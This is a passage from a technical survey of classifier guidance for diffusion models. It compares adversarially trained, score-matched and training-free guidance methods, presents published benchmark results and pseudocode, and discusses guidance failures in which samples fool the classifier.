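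With more noise ($\sigma=1$), the attack tended to produce one whole object, whereas with less ($\sigma=0.25$) it scattered features across the picture. The pictures Kaur and colleagues generated from a blurry random start often lacked overall coherence. A "solar dish", for instance, consisted of several overlapping dishes. They followed the gradient of the logit because it gave better-looking pictures than the cross-entropy loss, but guidance needs the gradient of the log-probability.

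Averaging can also help after training. *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) studies attacks that reconstruct a classifier's training images using an image generator. It averages the loss gradient over perturbed or transformed copies of the generated image, so that the gradient lies closer to the set of images the generator can produce.

### Explanations for recognisable gradients

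Srinivas and colleagues explain the effect by the directions in which a classifier is insensitive. At a point on the data manifold, they split the gradient into a part along the manifold and a part at right angles to it. Small random noise changes the classifier's output by an amount whose average square is proportional to the squared length of the gradient. The share that comes from off-manifold noise is

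$$\frac{\lVert\nabla^{\text{off}}f(x)\rVert^2}{\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2}.$$

A classifier that hardly reacts to off-manifold noise, a property called off-manifold robustness, has a gradient that lies almost along the manifold. The reverse is also true.

Neither an attack nor a penalty on the gradient distinguishes between directions along the image manifold and directions off it, so neither explains why training would remove more of the classifier's slope off the manifold. Srinivas and colleagues attribute the difference to the other part of the objective, the cross-entropy loss. A classifier has to change its output between a dog and a hen, so it needs some slope along the manifold, and removing that slope would raise the loss. Removing the slope off the manifold doesn't raise the loss, because there are no training images there.

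The bank's loan score from the previous section is a small example of this. Because taxes were always 40% of income, the bank could choose weights of 400.1 for income and $-1000$ for taxes without changing any decision. Of all the weights that give the same decisions, those with the shortest gradient are about 0.086 for income and 0.034 for taxes. Their ratio is 1 to 0.4, so this gradient points in the direction in which real applicants differ.

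Srinivas and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, using adversarial training, randomized smoothing and gradient penalties. They estimated the directions of the manifold with an autoencoder. As they strengthened each method, sensitivity to off-manifold noise fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed roughly constant. Beyond a certain strength, the classifiers also became insensitive along the manifold, and their accuracy dropped steeply. The gradients looked most like a diffusion model's score at intermediate strengths, so more adversarial training does not always make a classifier a better guide.

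This is good evidence that the two properties occur together, but Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have no rigorous proof that training causes off-manifold robustness. They compared the gradients with the score of the class, $\nabla_x\log p(x\mid y)$, which includes everything that makes a picture realistic, but the gradient for guidance should contain only what distinguishes the class from the others. So a gradient can lie entirely along the manifold and still point towards the wrong class.

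The connection also runs in the opposite direction. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers on clean images only and added a loss that turned their input gradients towards chosen targets. The best targets came from diffusion models, as the class score minus the unconditional score at a medium noise level. By Bayes' rule, this is the gradient that guidance needs. These are some of their CIFAR-10 results with an 18-layer ResNet, where the attacks had a Euclidean budget of 0.5:

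| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.6% | 0% |
| Gradients towards one fixed image per class | 79.5% | 46.6% |
| Gradients towards the class average | 81.4% | 47.3% |
| Gradients from diffusion models | 78.6% | 55.4% |
| Adversarial training | 86.8% | 60.8% |

A classifier with nearly correct guidance gradients is hard to attack, although it loses much of its accuracy on clean images. Even one arbitrary image per class gave most of the protection. This suggests that much of the benefit comes from gradients being consistent across images, and the rest from their being accurate. The experiment doesn't explain why adversarial training aligns gradients.

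*Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) treats a classifier as an energy-based model, which assigns low energy to probable images. After adversarial training, clean and attacked images have nearly the same energy, which the paper interprets as attacked images returning to regions of high density. This fits the off-manifold account but has limited bearing on guidance. Such models usually compute the energy from the sum of the exponentiated logits, so adding the same function of the image to every logit changes the energy but not the log-probability gradient that guidance uses.

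Recognisable gradients still fall far short of describing a class fully. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random pixels and followed the gradient of a class's log-probability until the classifier was 90% confident. They repeated this for 18 CIFAR-10 networks and estimated the number of directions in which the resulting images varied. The images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions for an ordinary network and still in about 250 for the networks most resistant to attack, compared with about 10 for photographs of a class.

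Nearly all of these images looked like noise, and the exceptions came from the networks most resistant to attack. One network that withstood attacks on 71% of test images produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer, and one that withstood 60% produced dogs and horses. A network that withstood 43% produced nothing recognisable. Studies that start from a photograph or a blurry average of the class therefore make these gradients look better than they are. A guided sampler also starts from noise, but the diffusion model's score helps keep it near realistic images, and its classifier can be trained on noisy images too.

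### Guidance with an adversarially trained classifier

Kawar and colleagues combined the two kinds of training. They trained a classifier from scratch because a ready-made adversarially trained one would never have received images as noisy as those in the middle of sampling. They used Dhariwal and Nichol's classifier architecture and trained it on ImageNet at 128 by 128 pixels. For each photograph, they picked a random $t$, made $x_t$, and ran PGD on it with a Euclidean budget of 0.5, a step size of 0.083 and at most 7 steps. They then trained the classifier on the attacked image with the correct label.

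They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier gave a wrong answer. Early in training, the classifier already gets most noisy images wrong, so it trains mainly on unattacked images. As it improves, the attacks need more steps to succeed and the examples become harder. They explain that without this early stopping, full attacks on very noisy images could overwhelm the classifier.

The attack's budget of 0.5 amounts to less than one brightness step per value, but it can still matter beside the noise because the attack uses all of it in one direction, while noise spreads over all directions. Noise of level $\sigma$ typically moves the image by $\sigma$ along any single direction. At $\sigma=1$ this is twice the attack's budget, but at $\sigma=0.01$ the budget is 50 times larger. The attack should therefore add most in the late steps, where noise smooths the classifier least.

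To compare the classifiers, Kawar and colleagues guided the same conditional diffusion model with each and generated 50,000 images. Each classifier used the guidance scale that gave it the lowest FID:

| Guidance | Scale | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5.91 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Noise-trained classifier | 0.5 | 2.97 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Noise-trained classifier with attacks | 1 | 2.85 | 0.82 | 0.56 |

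Guidance with the older classifier had already lowered FID by 2.94, and the attacks lowered it by another 0.12, or 4%. The gain is small, and the table gives only one value per method, so we can't tell how much it would vary between training runs. On CIFAR-10 the best FID was 7.58 with attacks, 7.62 without them and 7.67 with no guidance. Changing the attack's budget or number of steps made little difference there.

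The lower recall comes from the larger guidance scale. At equal scales, the classifier trained on attacked images has the same or better precision and recall throughout:

| Scale | Precision without attacks | Precision with attacks | Recall without attacks | Recall with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
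| 2 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.37 | 0.39 |

The same scale can guide samples more strongly with one classifier than with the other, because their gradients can differ in length, so it is better to compare them at equal precision. The older classifier reaches a precision of 0.86 at scale 4 with a recall of 0.37, while the newer one reaches it at scale 2 with a recall of 0.47. The improvement in recall is more substantial than the one in FID, and it appears only when guidance is strong.

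Kawar and colleagues also had people compare images made with the new and old classifiers. They generated 200 pairs, using the same label and random seed within each pair, and asked which image was "more realistic, and more aligned to the description". Of 5,018 answers, 40.4% favoured the new classifier, 32.4% favoured the old one, and the rest expressed no preference. More people chose the new classifier's image in 123 pairs and the old one's in 63. The preference is too consistent to be chance, but it is modest. In a handful of the paper's examples, the old classifier gave better lighting, colour or focus.

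The survey has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. It used the new classifier at scale 1 and the old one at 0.5, as the FID comparison did. A larger scale makes images more typical of their class, and people may have preferred them for that reason. Pairs with matched precision would have shown more clearly what training on attacked images contributed.

Their theoretical argument for adversarial training is weaker than the experiments. They reason that the attack depends on the classifier's gradient, so any change to the gradient must also change the loss. But the change they have in mind, from Srinivas and Fleuret, adds the same function to every logit, which changes neither the attack nor the loss.

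The min-max objective doesn't guarantee accurate gradients any more than cross-entropy does. A ripple that changes the loss by at most $1/n$ at every point also changes the worst loss within any budget by at most $1/n$, but it can still change the slope by about 1. Seven steps of PGD only approximate the maximum, and a steep ripple could even misdirect them and make the classifier seem more robust than it is.

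Ho and Salimans worried that guidance might improve FID and the Inception Score by fooling the classifiers behind them. Kawar and colleagues reply that recognisable gradients "cannot be thought of as 'adversarial' to performance metrics". The survey gives this claim some support, since people also preferred the new images. But a gradient with visible feathers can also contain a faint pattern that could influence the features used to compute FID, and Kawar and colleagues did not test for this. Dai and colleagues also showed that guided samples can fool adversarially trained classifiers.

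The method remains in use. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) trains its classifier on PGD attacks and cites Kawar and colleagues for the idea. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained ImageNet networks for the related task of finding realistic changes to an image that would change a classifier's decision.

### Matching the score directly

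Noise and attacks influence the gradient only indirectly. Chao and colleagues put the gradient into the loss. Ideally, one would penalise the squared difference between the classifier's gradient and the true one, but the true gradient is too expensive to compute because it involves the whole dataset. Their denoising likelihood score matching avoids this with the same device that trains a diffusion model. For a clean image $x$ with label $y$ and a noisy copy $\tilde x=x+\sigma\epsilon$, the loss is

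$$\tfrac12\Big\lVert\nabla_{\tilde x}\log p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)+s(\tilde x)-\frac{x-\tilde x}{\sigma^2}\Big\rVert^2,$$

where $s$ is the score from a finished, unconditional diffusion model. The last term points from the noisy copy back to the clean image. Many clean hens could have produced the same $\tilde x$, and the best prediction under a squared error is the average over them, which equals the score of noisy hens. The classifier's gradient therefore has to supply whatever is missing between the unconditional score and the score of hens. Chao and colleagues prove that, with an exact $s$, this loss differs from the ideal one only by a constant.

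Chao and colleagues train the diffusion model first, then keep its weights fixed while they train the classifier. On real images the new loss was unstable by itself, so they added the usual cross-entropy loss. On their toy dataset of two crescents, the combination cut the average gradient error from about 0.19 to 0.05. With cross-entropy alone, the gradient error grew during training even as the cross-entropy fell. The ripple argument implies that loss and slope can separate in this way, and here they did so in a network that nobody had altered to produce the effect.

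The results on small photographs, all without extra scaling of the gradient, were these:

| Dataset | Classifier's loss | FID | Precision | Recall | Classification accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy | 4.10 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| CIFAR-10 | Cross-entropy and score matching | 2.25 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy | 4.52 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100 | Cross-entropy and score matching | 3.86 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.28 |

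The classification accuracy score is the accuracy on real photographs of a classifier trained only on generated images. This score rose sharply, which suggests that many more images belonged to the intended class. Precision fell slightly, but it ignores labels, so a good picture of a cat counts in full even if the sampler was supposed to draw a dog. When Chao and colleagues computed precision separately for each class on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.51 to 0.56. Scaling up the ordinary classifier's gradient raised it more, to 0.70, but cut recall within each class from 0.59 to 0.42, while score matching raised recall to 0.61.

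Part of the gain may come from offsetting the diffusion model's errors. The loss contains the learned score $s$ instead of the true score, so the classifier's gradient can also compensate for some of the errors in $s$. This helps sampling, but it ties the classifier to one diffusion model, so the classifier might work less well with another.

The method also takes more computation to train, because each update has to differentiate the classifier's gradient with respect to its weights. Kawar and colleagues object that the classifier can't begin training until the diffusion model is finished, and that Chao and colleagues demonstrated the method only on images of 32 by 32 pixels. Still, Chao and colleagues improved FID on CIFAR-10 far more than Kawar and colleagues did by training on attacked images. The two experiments used different diffusion models and computed FID from different numbers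 of images, however, and neither paper compares the two methods directly.

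## Plugging in a classifier trained on clean images

A classifier trained on noisy images works only with its own list of labels and one diffusion model's noise. To steer towards anything else, such as a face that matches a given photograph, someone has to train another network on noisy images. Thousands of networks that label, segment or compare clean images are free to download, and using one unchanged would take much less work. In *Universal Guidance for Diffusion Models*, Bansal, Chu and colleagues (2023) note that an earlier team used CLIP for guidance only after retraining it from scratch on noisy images. Training-free guidance skips this retraining, so a clean-image network has to steer samples that look nothing like its training data.

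### What noise does to a clean-image classifier

*Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, by Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues, measures how soon such a classifier fails as noise is added. They trained two copies of a small classifier, MobileNetV3, to recognise one attribute ("female") in 64-by-64-pixel face photographs from CelebA. They trained one copy on clean photographs and the other on photographs with the noise of a 400-step diffusion model. The clean-image classifier's accuracy fell to chance before step 100. At step 100 of their noise schedule, a sample still contains the photograph at 88% of its original strength, plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.48. Sampling runs from step 400 down, so this classifier's labels would be no better than chance for more than three quarters of the process.

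Its gradient is unstable as well. Vaeth and colleagues took a photograph, added the same noise pattern at two neighbouring strengths, and compared the classifier's gradients:

$$S_g=\frac{\lVert\nabla f(x_t)-\nabla f(x_{t-1})\rVert}{\lVert x_t-x_{t-1}\rVert}.$$

Here $f$ is the classifier's output. A large value means that two almost identical samples get very different pushes. The clean-image classifier had much larger values than the noise-trained one. Using the clean-image classifier directly to guide sampling pushed the samples so far off course that the diffusion model could not correct them and produced no usable images.

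### Classifying the clean-image estimate

The standard approach keeps the classifier unchanged and feeds it the clean-image estimate $\hat x_0$ instead of the noisy image. The diffusion model already produces this estimate of the finished picture at every step, and it contains no added noise.

Tweedie's formula explains what kind of guess it is. Since the score is the average noise in $x_t$ divided by $-\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$, removing that noise and rescaling gives the average clean image:

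$$\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]=\frac{x_t+(1-\alpha_t)\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(x_t)}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} .$$

Replacing the score with the network's noise prediction turns the right-hand side into $\hat x_0$. The estimate is therefore an average over possible pictures, and its accuracy depends on the accuracy of the noise prediction.

Training-free guidance runs the diffusion model on $x_t$ to form the estimate $\hat x_0$, then runs the classifier on that estimate. It backpropagates through the classifier and then the diffusion model to the pixels of $x_t$. The sampler adds the resulting gradient, $\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)$, in place of a noise-trained classifier's gradient. In the CelebA test, classifying the estimate instead of the noisy sample restored high accuracy across the noise levels.

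Backpropagating through the diffusion model changes the gradient in a useful way. If the noise prediction is exact, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y\mid\hat x_0)=\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\;\mathrm{Cov}[x_0\mid x_t]\;\nabla_{\hat x_0}\log p(y\mid\hat x_0).$$

The covariance matrix describes how pixel values vary together among the clean images that could have produced $x_t$. If the classifier's gradient contains faint static, multiplying the gradient by this matrix removes almost all of it, because those images hardly vary in the direction of the static. A change from a dog's ears to a hen's comb survives, because some of the possible images show a dog and others show a hen.

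*Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance*, by Shen, Jiang and colleagues, gives an example from human motion in which the same multiplication by the covariance is essential. The loss depends only on where a walking figure stands in the last frame, so its gradient with respect to the estimated motion is zero in all earlier frames. Following that gradient moves the figure to the target only in the last frame. The gradient with respect to the noisy motion includes the covariance, which links the frames, so following it bends the whole walk towards the target.

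A real diffusion model only approximates this filter. Its training penalises errors in the predicted noise but does not directly constrain how the prediction changes with the input. Kassis and colleagues' attacks on purification show that adversarial gradients can get through a real denoiser.

Backpropagating through both networks takes more memory, an increase that Vaeth and colleagues call dramatic. Backpropagation needs the intermediate results of the diffusion model as well as those of the classifier, and the diffusion model is usually much larger.

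### The loss of an average

Even with a perfect diffusion model, classifying the estimate does not give the probability that guidance needs. That probability averages the classifier's output over all possible clean images, whereas training-free guidance averages the images and then classifies the result once:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(y\mid x_0)\,\big|\,x_t\big]\quad\text{is replaced by}\quad p\big(y\,\big|\,\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\big).$$

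Suppose a noisy sample is equally likely to become a hen or a dog, so the correct probability of "hen" is 50%. The denoiser's estimate of the clean image is a blend of the two animals. The classifier was never trained on blends, so it could give "hen" a probability of 2% or 90%.

Mathematicians call the difference between these two quantities a Jensen gap. *Decoupled Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems on Function Spaces* (2026) notes that the replacement is exact only when the probability is a linear function of the clean image. An image classifier's probabilities are highly nonlinear functions of the image.

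The two-Gaussian example shows the size of the error in a mild case. At $\alpha_t=0.01$, near the start of sampling, a noisy value of $x_t=1$ has a 55% probability of belonging to the "plus" class. The clean-image estimate is about 0.20, to which the clean classifier assigns a 60% probability. At $x_t=0$, the correct gradient is 0.1 and the training-free one is 0.199, almost twice as large. The training-free gradient still points the right way here, and the excess disappears as $\alpha_t$ approaches 1, but with photographs the direction can be wrong too.

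Chung and colleagues bounded the gap in 2022, when they introduced diffusion posterior sampling (DPS) for restoring damaged images. *HybridLinker* (2025) restates the bound as proportional to the average distance between the estimate and the clean images that could have produced the sample. The bound therefore tightens as sampling proceeds and fewer clean images remain possible. But *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (2026) objects that the bound covers the probability density but not its gradient, which moves the sample. This objection is sound, as the ripple example showed.

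One could try to narrow the gap by classifying several possible clean images. Loss-guided diffusion (LGD) adds Gaussian noise to the estimate several times and averages over the copies. Shen and colleagues argue that, for images, this cannot approximate the average over possible clean images. In a space with so many dimensions, all the copies lie at nearly the same distance from the estimate, on a thin shell that probably contains none of the possible clean images. For example, adding noise to a blurred bird does not produce any of the sharp birds that the sample might become.

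### What the main methods add

Ye, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *TFG*, showed that five well-known methods are special cases of one algorithm with different settings. They then tested all of them on the same tasks. In the label tests, a separate classifier judged whether the images had the intended label:

| Method | What distinguishes it | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 FID | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet FID |
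|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPS | The basic method: classify the estimate, backpropagate to the noisy sample | 50.1% | 172 | 38.8% | 193 |
| LGD | Averages over noisy copies of the estimate | 32.2% | 102 | 11.5% | 210 |
| FreeDoM | Can repeat each step; varies the strength over time | 34.8% | 135 | 19.7% | 200 |
| MPGD | Stops the gradient at the estimate | 38.0% | 88 | 6.8% | 239 |
| Universal Guidance | Can repeat each step; also optimises the estimate directly | 45.9% | 94 | 25.5% | 205 |
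| TFG | Combines all of these and searches for the settings | 52.0% | 92 | 40.9% | 176 |

The ImageNet test used only four classes, and the CIFAR-10 FIDs come from 2,048 images per label, so neither compares directly with the FIDs in earlier sections. More importantly, Ye and colleagues ran every method without repeated steps. By their theorem, FreeDoM without repeats has exactly the same range of settings as DPS. The 15-point gap between the two on CIFAR-10 must therefore come from the choice of guidance strengths, so the table ranks settings as much as methods.

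Repetition turns out to be the most valuable ingredient. After a guided step from $x_t$ to $x_{t-1}$, the sampler adds just enough noise to return to level $t$,

$$x_t\leftarrow\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;x_{t-1}+\sqrt{1-\frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}}\;\epsilon,$$

and takes the guided step again. Authors call this recurrence, resampling or time travel. With two passes per step, TFG's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 52.0% to 66.8%, and with four passes to 77.1%. Noise-trained guidance reached 85%. On ImageNet, four passes raised accuracy from 40.9% to 59.8%. The benefit does not continue for ever, since FID became worse at around ten passes.

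Shen and colleagues attribute the benefit of recurrence to the fresh noise. Adding noise to a faulty sample and to a good one makes them harder to tell apart, so each pass removes some of the fault. They prove a bound in which the distance to the correct distribution shrinks with every pass. For images, however, the factor in the bound is so close to 1 that it guarantees practically no improvement, so the measured gains are far better evidence than the theorem that recurrence helps.

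Universal Guidance also changes the estimate directly. Starting from $\hat x_0$, it takes several gradient steps on the classifier's loss to find a change $\Delta$, then lowers the noise prediction by $\sqrt{\alpha_t/(1-\alpha_t)}\,\Delta$ so that the sampler moves toward $\hat x_0+\Delta$. This inner loop is a targeted attack on the estimate without a norm budget. It doesn't denoise between steps, so it relies on later sampling steps to remove any static. Bansal and colleagues introduced it because the gradient through the diffusion model was sometimes too weak. When they guided an ImageNet model with an object detector, that gradient alone gave realistic pictures with the wrong objects or the right objects in the wrong place. Adding the inner loop corrected both problems in the examples they show.

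They tuned the settings for each task. The guidance strength was 6 for matching a style with CLIP, 100 for the object detector, 400 for a segmentation network and 20,000 for a face recogniser, each multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}$. The number of passes per step ranged from 2 to 10. They judged the results by eye, and their one experiment with class labels used Dhariwal and Nichol's noise-trained classifier, so the paper offers little evidence about clean-image classifiers in particular.

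In one comparison by Ye and colleagues, backpropagating to the noisy sample, which takes more compute, gave an accuracy of 65.8% and an FID of 90.6, while stopping at the estimate of the clean image gave 36.2% and 101. They also found that averaging over one, two or four noisy copies made no difference, and concluded that the added noise helps but a precise average does not. Increasing the guidance strength as the noise falls worked better than keeping it constant or decreasing it on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

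### A low loss without the class

Shen and colleagues found that training-free guidance lowers the classifier's loss even if it does not follow the correct gradient. Under certain smoothness conditions, each guidance step multiplies the loss on the estimate by at most $1-\kappa_1$. The denoising step that follows may raise the loss by a factor of at most $1/(1-\kappa_2)$. If $\kappa_2$ is smaller than $\kappa_1$, the loss falls from step to step. Early in sampling, the estimate changes too much for this to hold, so the loss should fluctuate.

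They tested this with a clean-image ResNet-50 guiding an ImageNet diffusion model towards "indigo bird". For comparison, they computed the classifier's loss on 100 real photographs of indigo birds. During guidance, the loss fluctuated at first and then dropped quickly, as predicted. But it also reached a low level in a run whose picture failed to show the bird, so monitoring the loss during sampling would not have revealed the failure. Two plotted runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that a low loss does not prove success. The theorem does not guarantee success either, because a successful adversarial attack also lowers the loss.

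They attribute this to a clean-image classifier being less smooth than a noise-trained one. A less smooth gradient also causes larger errors at a given number of sampling steps, so training-free guidance needs more steps.

Random augmentation is their remedy for adversarial gradients. It computes the loss on several transformed copies of the estimate, each shifted, resized, recoloured or partly covered at random, and averages the gradients:

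$$g=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_{x_t}\,L\big(T_i(\hat x_0),y\big).$$

The linear hen-and-dog classifier shows why this can help. If its weights are random static, shifting the picture by a pixel lines each weight up with a different pixel value. Averaging over ten shifts shrinks the static in the gradient to about $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 32%, of its size. Weights that trace a hen's outline change little under small shifts, so the outline stays. The pictures that Shen and colleagues made from ResNet-50's gradient were unrecognisable before they averaged over transformations, and showed the target bird's colour and shape once they used ten. They also prove that averaging over added noise makes a loss smoother, but that proof doesn't cover shifting and resizing, so the pictures are better evidence for the method.

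Augmentation adds little time because the diffusion model runs only once per step, however many copies the classifier processes. A CLIP-guided step took 0.541 seconds without augmentation, 0.571 with ten copies and 0.625 with thirty.

To speed up convergence, they borrowed the Polyak step size from optimisation. The usual version divides the gap between the current and the lowest possible loss by the squared length of the gradient. The lowest loss is unknown here, so they put the length of the noise prediction in place of the gap:

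$$x_{t-1}\leftarrow x_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\lVert\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g .$$

A small gradient now produces a large step, which helps when the sample is far from the target and the classifier responds weakly. With 50 sampling steps, FreeDoM could not turn a face to the left if the unguided sample faced right, but it could with Polyak steps. However, the substitution can cause a very large step when the classifier is already confident. A true Polyak step shrinks as the loss approaches its minimum, but the noise prediction keeps roughly the same length.

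Shen and colleagues added both remedies to FreeDoM and generated faces to match 1,000 segmentation maps, sketches and texts. "Distance" measures the mismatch with the given condition, and lower is better:

| Condition | Distance, FreeDoM | Distance, with remedies | FID, FreeDoM | FID, with remedies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation map | 1657.0 | 1575.7 | 38.65 | 33.31 |
| Sketch | 34.21 | 30.41 | 52.18 | 41.26 |
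| Text | 11.17 | 10.72 | 46.13 | 41.25 |

Guidance itself minimises this kind of distance, so a lower value could be partly adversarial, but FID improved as well. On ImageNet with text prompts, the agreement between picture and text rose from 25.9 to 27.7. One version of CLIP guided the sampler, and a larger one measured the agreement. This is a better test than scoring the images with the model that guided them, though two versions of CLIP may share weaknesses.

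These tests don't separate the effects of the individual remedies. The human-motion experiment comes closer to doing so, because its loss is a plain formula rather than a network that could be fooled, and Shen and colleagues left out the augmentation. For the prompt "the person is walking", the squared distance from the target fell from 1.64 with FreeDoM to 0.43 with their method, and the penalty for touching an obstacle fell from 7.55 to 0.31. Each figure averages only 30 motions, but their method improved on FreeDoM for all four prompts.

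### Averaging the gradient over time

Vaeth and colleagues worked on the instability between steps. In their measurements, the clean-image estimate made the gradient much more stable than classifying the noisy sample did, but it stayed less stable than the gradient of a noise-trained classifier. They therefore averaged it over the sampling steps:

$$m\leftarrow\beta\,m+(1-\beta)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the new gradient and the sampler adds $m$ in its place. With $\beta=0.99$, the stability matched that of the noise-trained classifier over much of the noise range.

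The average starts at zero, and Vaeth and colleagues deliberately did not correct for this. After 69 steps it has only half the weight of a full average, and after 100 steps 63%. This also weakens early guidance, when the gradient is least reliable. Their experiments don't separate this effect from the smoothing, and a simple schedule that starts guidance late might give part of the same gain.

They compared the guided samples with unguided ones. The class FID in these results uses only real images of the target class, so it falls when more samples resemble that class. On CelebA, the best setting reached a class FID of 13.9, better than guidance with the noise-trained classifier. SportBalls is an artificial collection of pictures, each showing one of three kinds of ball on a white background, and the target was a baseball:

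| SportBalls | Accuracy | FID against all images | Class FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 29.6% | 54.4 | 155.2 |
| Clean-image estimate and moving average | 91.1% | 69.6 | 18.5 |

FID against all images rises because the samples no longer include the other two balls.

The accuracy figures are weak evidence by themselves because the same classifier guided the samples and scored them, so an adversarial pattern would count as a success. Class FID is computed with a different network, and its drop from 155 to 18.5 would be hard to explain unless most of the pictures really showed baseballs. The evidence is weaker for CelebA-HQ, a set of larger face photographs. The guiding classifier labelled more than 99% of the samples "female", but class FID improved by only 7.5 points, and Vaeth and colleagues describe the male faces as slightly altered towards what the classifier treats as female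 features. Some of these changes may have affected the classifier's label more than they would affect a person's judgement.

A moving average of the gradients cancels pushes that change direction from one step to the next, but not a push that is wrong in the same way every time, such as the one from the linear classifier whose weights look like static. Averaging over transformed copies of the image addresses that problem, so the two methods complement each other.

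Belardi, Lovelace and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Moments are Surprisingly Effective for Plug-and-Play Diffusion Sampling*, used Adam, the standard optimiser for training neural networks. Adam keeps a moving average of the gradient and divides each entry by its recent typical size. Adding Adam to DPS raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 9.9 points. It also improved guidance with a noise-trained classifier on ImageNet by more than 19 points, so unstable gradients also occur with classifiers trained on noisy images. Vaeth and colleagues had tried Adam too and found it worse than the plain moving average, because the division amplified differences between steps. The two groups used different data, and Belardi and colleagues also corrected for the moving averages starting at zero and tuned their settings automatically. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement.

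On ImageNet, Belardi and colleagues found that with a clean-image classifier, every method except theirs produced the intended class about as often as chance. The intended label was among the ten most probable for about 1% of the other methods' images, compared with 10.5% for DPS with Adam. Ye and colleagues had reported accuracies of up to 41% without repeated steps, but they tested four classes and chose the settings that gave the highest accuracy. Belardi and colleagues found that tuning for accuracy encouraged adversarial examples, so they tuned for CMMD, a measure of image quality similar in purpose to FID, and judged accuracy with three classifiers that weren't used for guidance. The large gap between the two papers suggests that the published accuracy of these methods depends heavily on how the settings were chosen.

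### Successors with and without gradients

Other work improves the classifier or the estimate. *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation* (2023) adjusts a ready-made classifier so that its confidence is better calibrated, and reports improvements of up to 20% for several ImageNet diffusion models. In *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, Lee and Lee (2026) look for diffusion models whose estimates are more accurate at high noise (discussed in the next section).

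*TFG-Flow* (2025) extends the framework of Ye and colleagues to flow models, close relatives of diffusion models, for data that mix continuous and discrete parts. *Training-Free Guidance Beyond Differentiability* (2025) handles objectives that have no gradient. It uses a tree search, generating several candidates at steps during generation and keeping the promising ones.

Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026), in *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, drop the classifier's gradient altogether. Early in sampling, they push the sample along the difference between two simple denoisers, one fitted to examples of the target class and one to all the data. This is a rough version of the exact guidance gradient. Later they add a fixed direction to the activations inside the diffusion model, which they learn beforehand from labelled examples. These are their results on CIFAR-10, with the time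 for 16 images on one A100 GPU:

| Method | Accuracy | FID | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TFG with four passes per step | 77.1% | 73.9 | 101.7 s |
| Noise-trained classifier | 86.0% | 41.9 | 6.9 s |
| Wang and colleagues | 96.6% | 41.4 | 6.2 s |

On the four ImageNet classes, accuracy was 75.8%, compared with 59.8% for TFG. For bird species mostly missing from ImageNet, it was 14.1%, compared with 2.2%. The method needs labelled pictures of the target, so it can't replace a ready-made network when no such pictures are available. But when they are available, these results leave little reason to prefer a clean-image classifier's gradient.

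### The procedure

The code below shows how the pieces fit together for someone who has only a ready-made classifier. The array `a` holds the values of $\alpha_t$, and the comments give the choice at each line.

```
x = random noise;  m = 0
for t = T, ..., 1:
  repeat k times:                 # k = 1 is fastest; up to 4 helped
    eps = diffusion_model(x, t)
    x0  = (x - sqrt(1 - a[t]) * eps) / sqrt(a[t])
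                                  # classify this, never x itself
    L   = average of -log p(y | T_i(x0)), i = 1..n
                                  # n = 10 random transformations
    g   = -gradient of L with respect to x
                                  # with respect to x0: less memory,
                                  # but lower accuracy
    m   = 0.99 * m + 0.01 * g     # or Adam, with its own tuning
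    x_next = sampler_step(x, eps, t) + s[t] * m
                                  # let s[t] rise as the noise falls
    if another pass follows:
      x = sqrt(a[t]/a[t-1]) * x_next
          + sqrt(1 - a[t]/a[t-1]) * fresh noise
  x = x_next
```

Different groups tested these parts separately, so the strength $s$ must be retuned for each classifier and each combination. It is safer to tune $s$ using an image-quality measure together with the labels of a classifier not used for guidance. The guiding classifier's own accuracy is the wrong target, because the settings that maximise it may be the ones that best fool that classifier.

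## Samples that satisfy the classifier but stop looking real

A guidance strength that gives high classifier accuracy can also distort images, because accuracy counts every image the classifier accepts. Lee and Lee distinguish two kinds of guidance failure. In a graceful failure, the sampler misses the requested class but produces a realistic image, such as a good picture of the wrong bird. In a catastrophic failure, the sample leaves the data manifold, and the image is distorted or repeats a pattern that the classifier scores highly. Accuracy counts the distorted image as a success and the wrong bird as a failure, even though the wrong bird is the smaller problem for a user, who may get the right one by trying again with fresh noise. If the guidance strength distorts most images, another attempt will probably fail too.

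### How strong guidance moves a sample off the manifold

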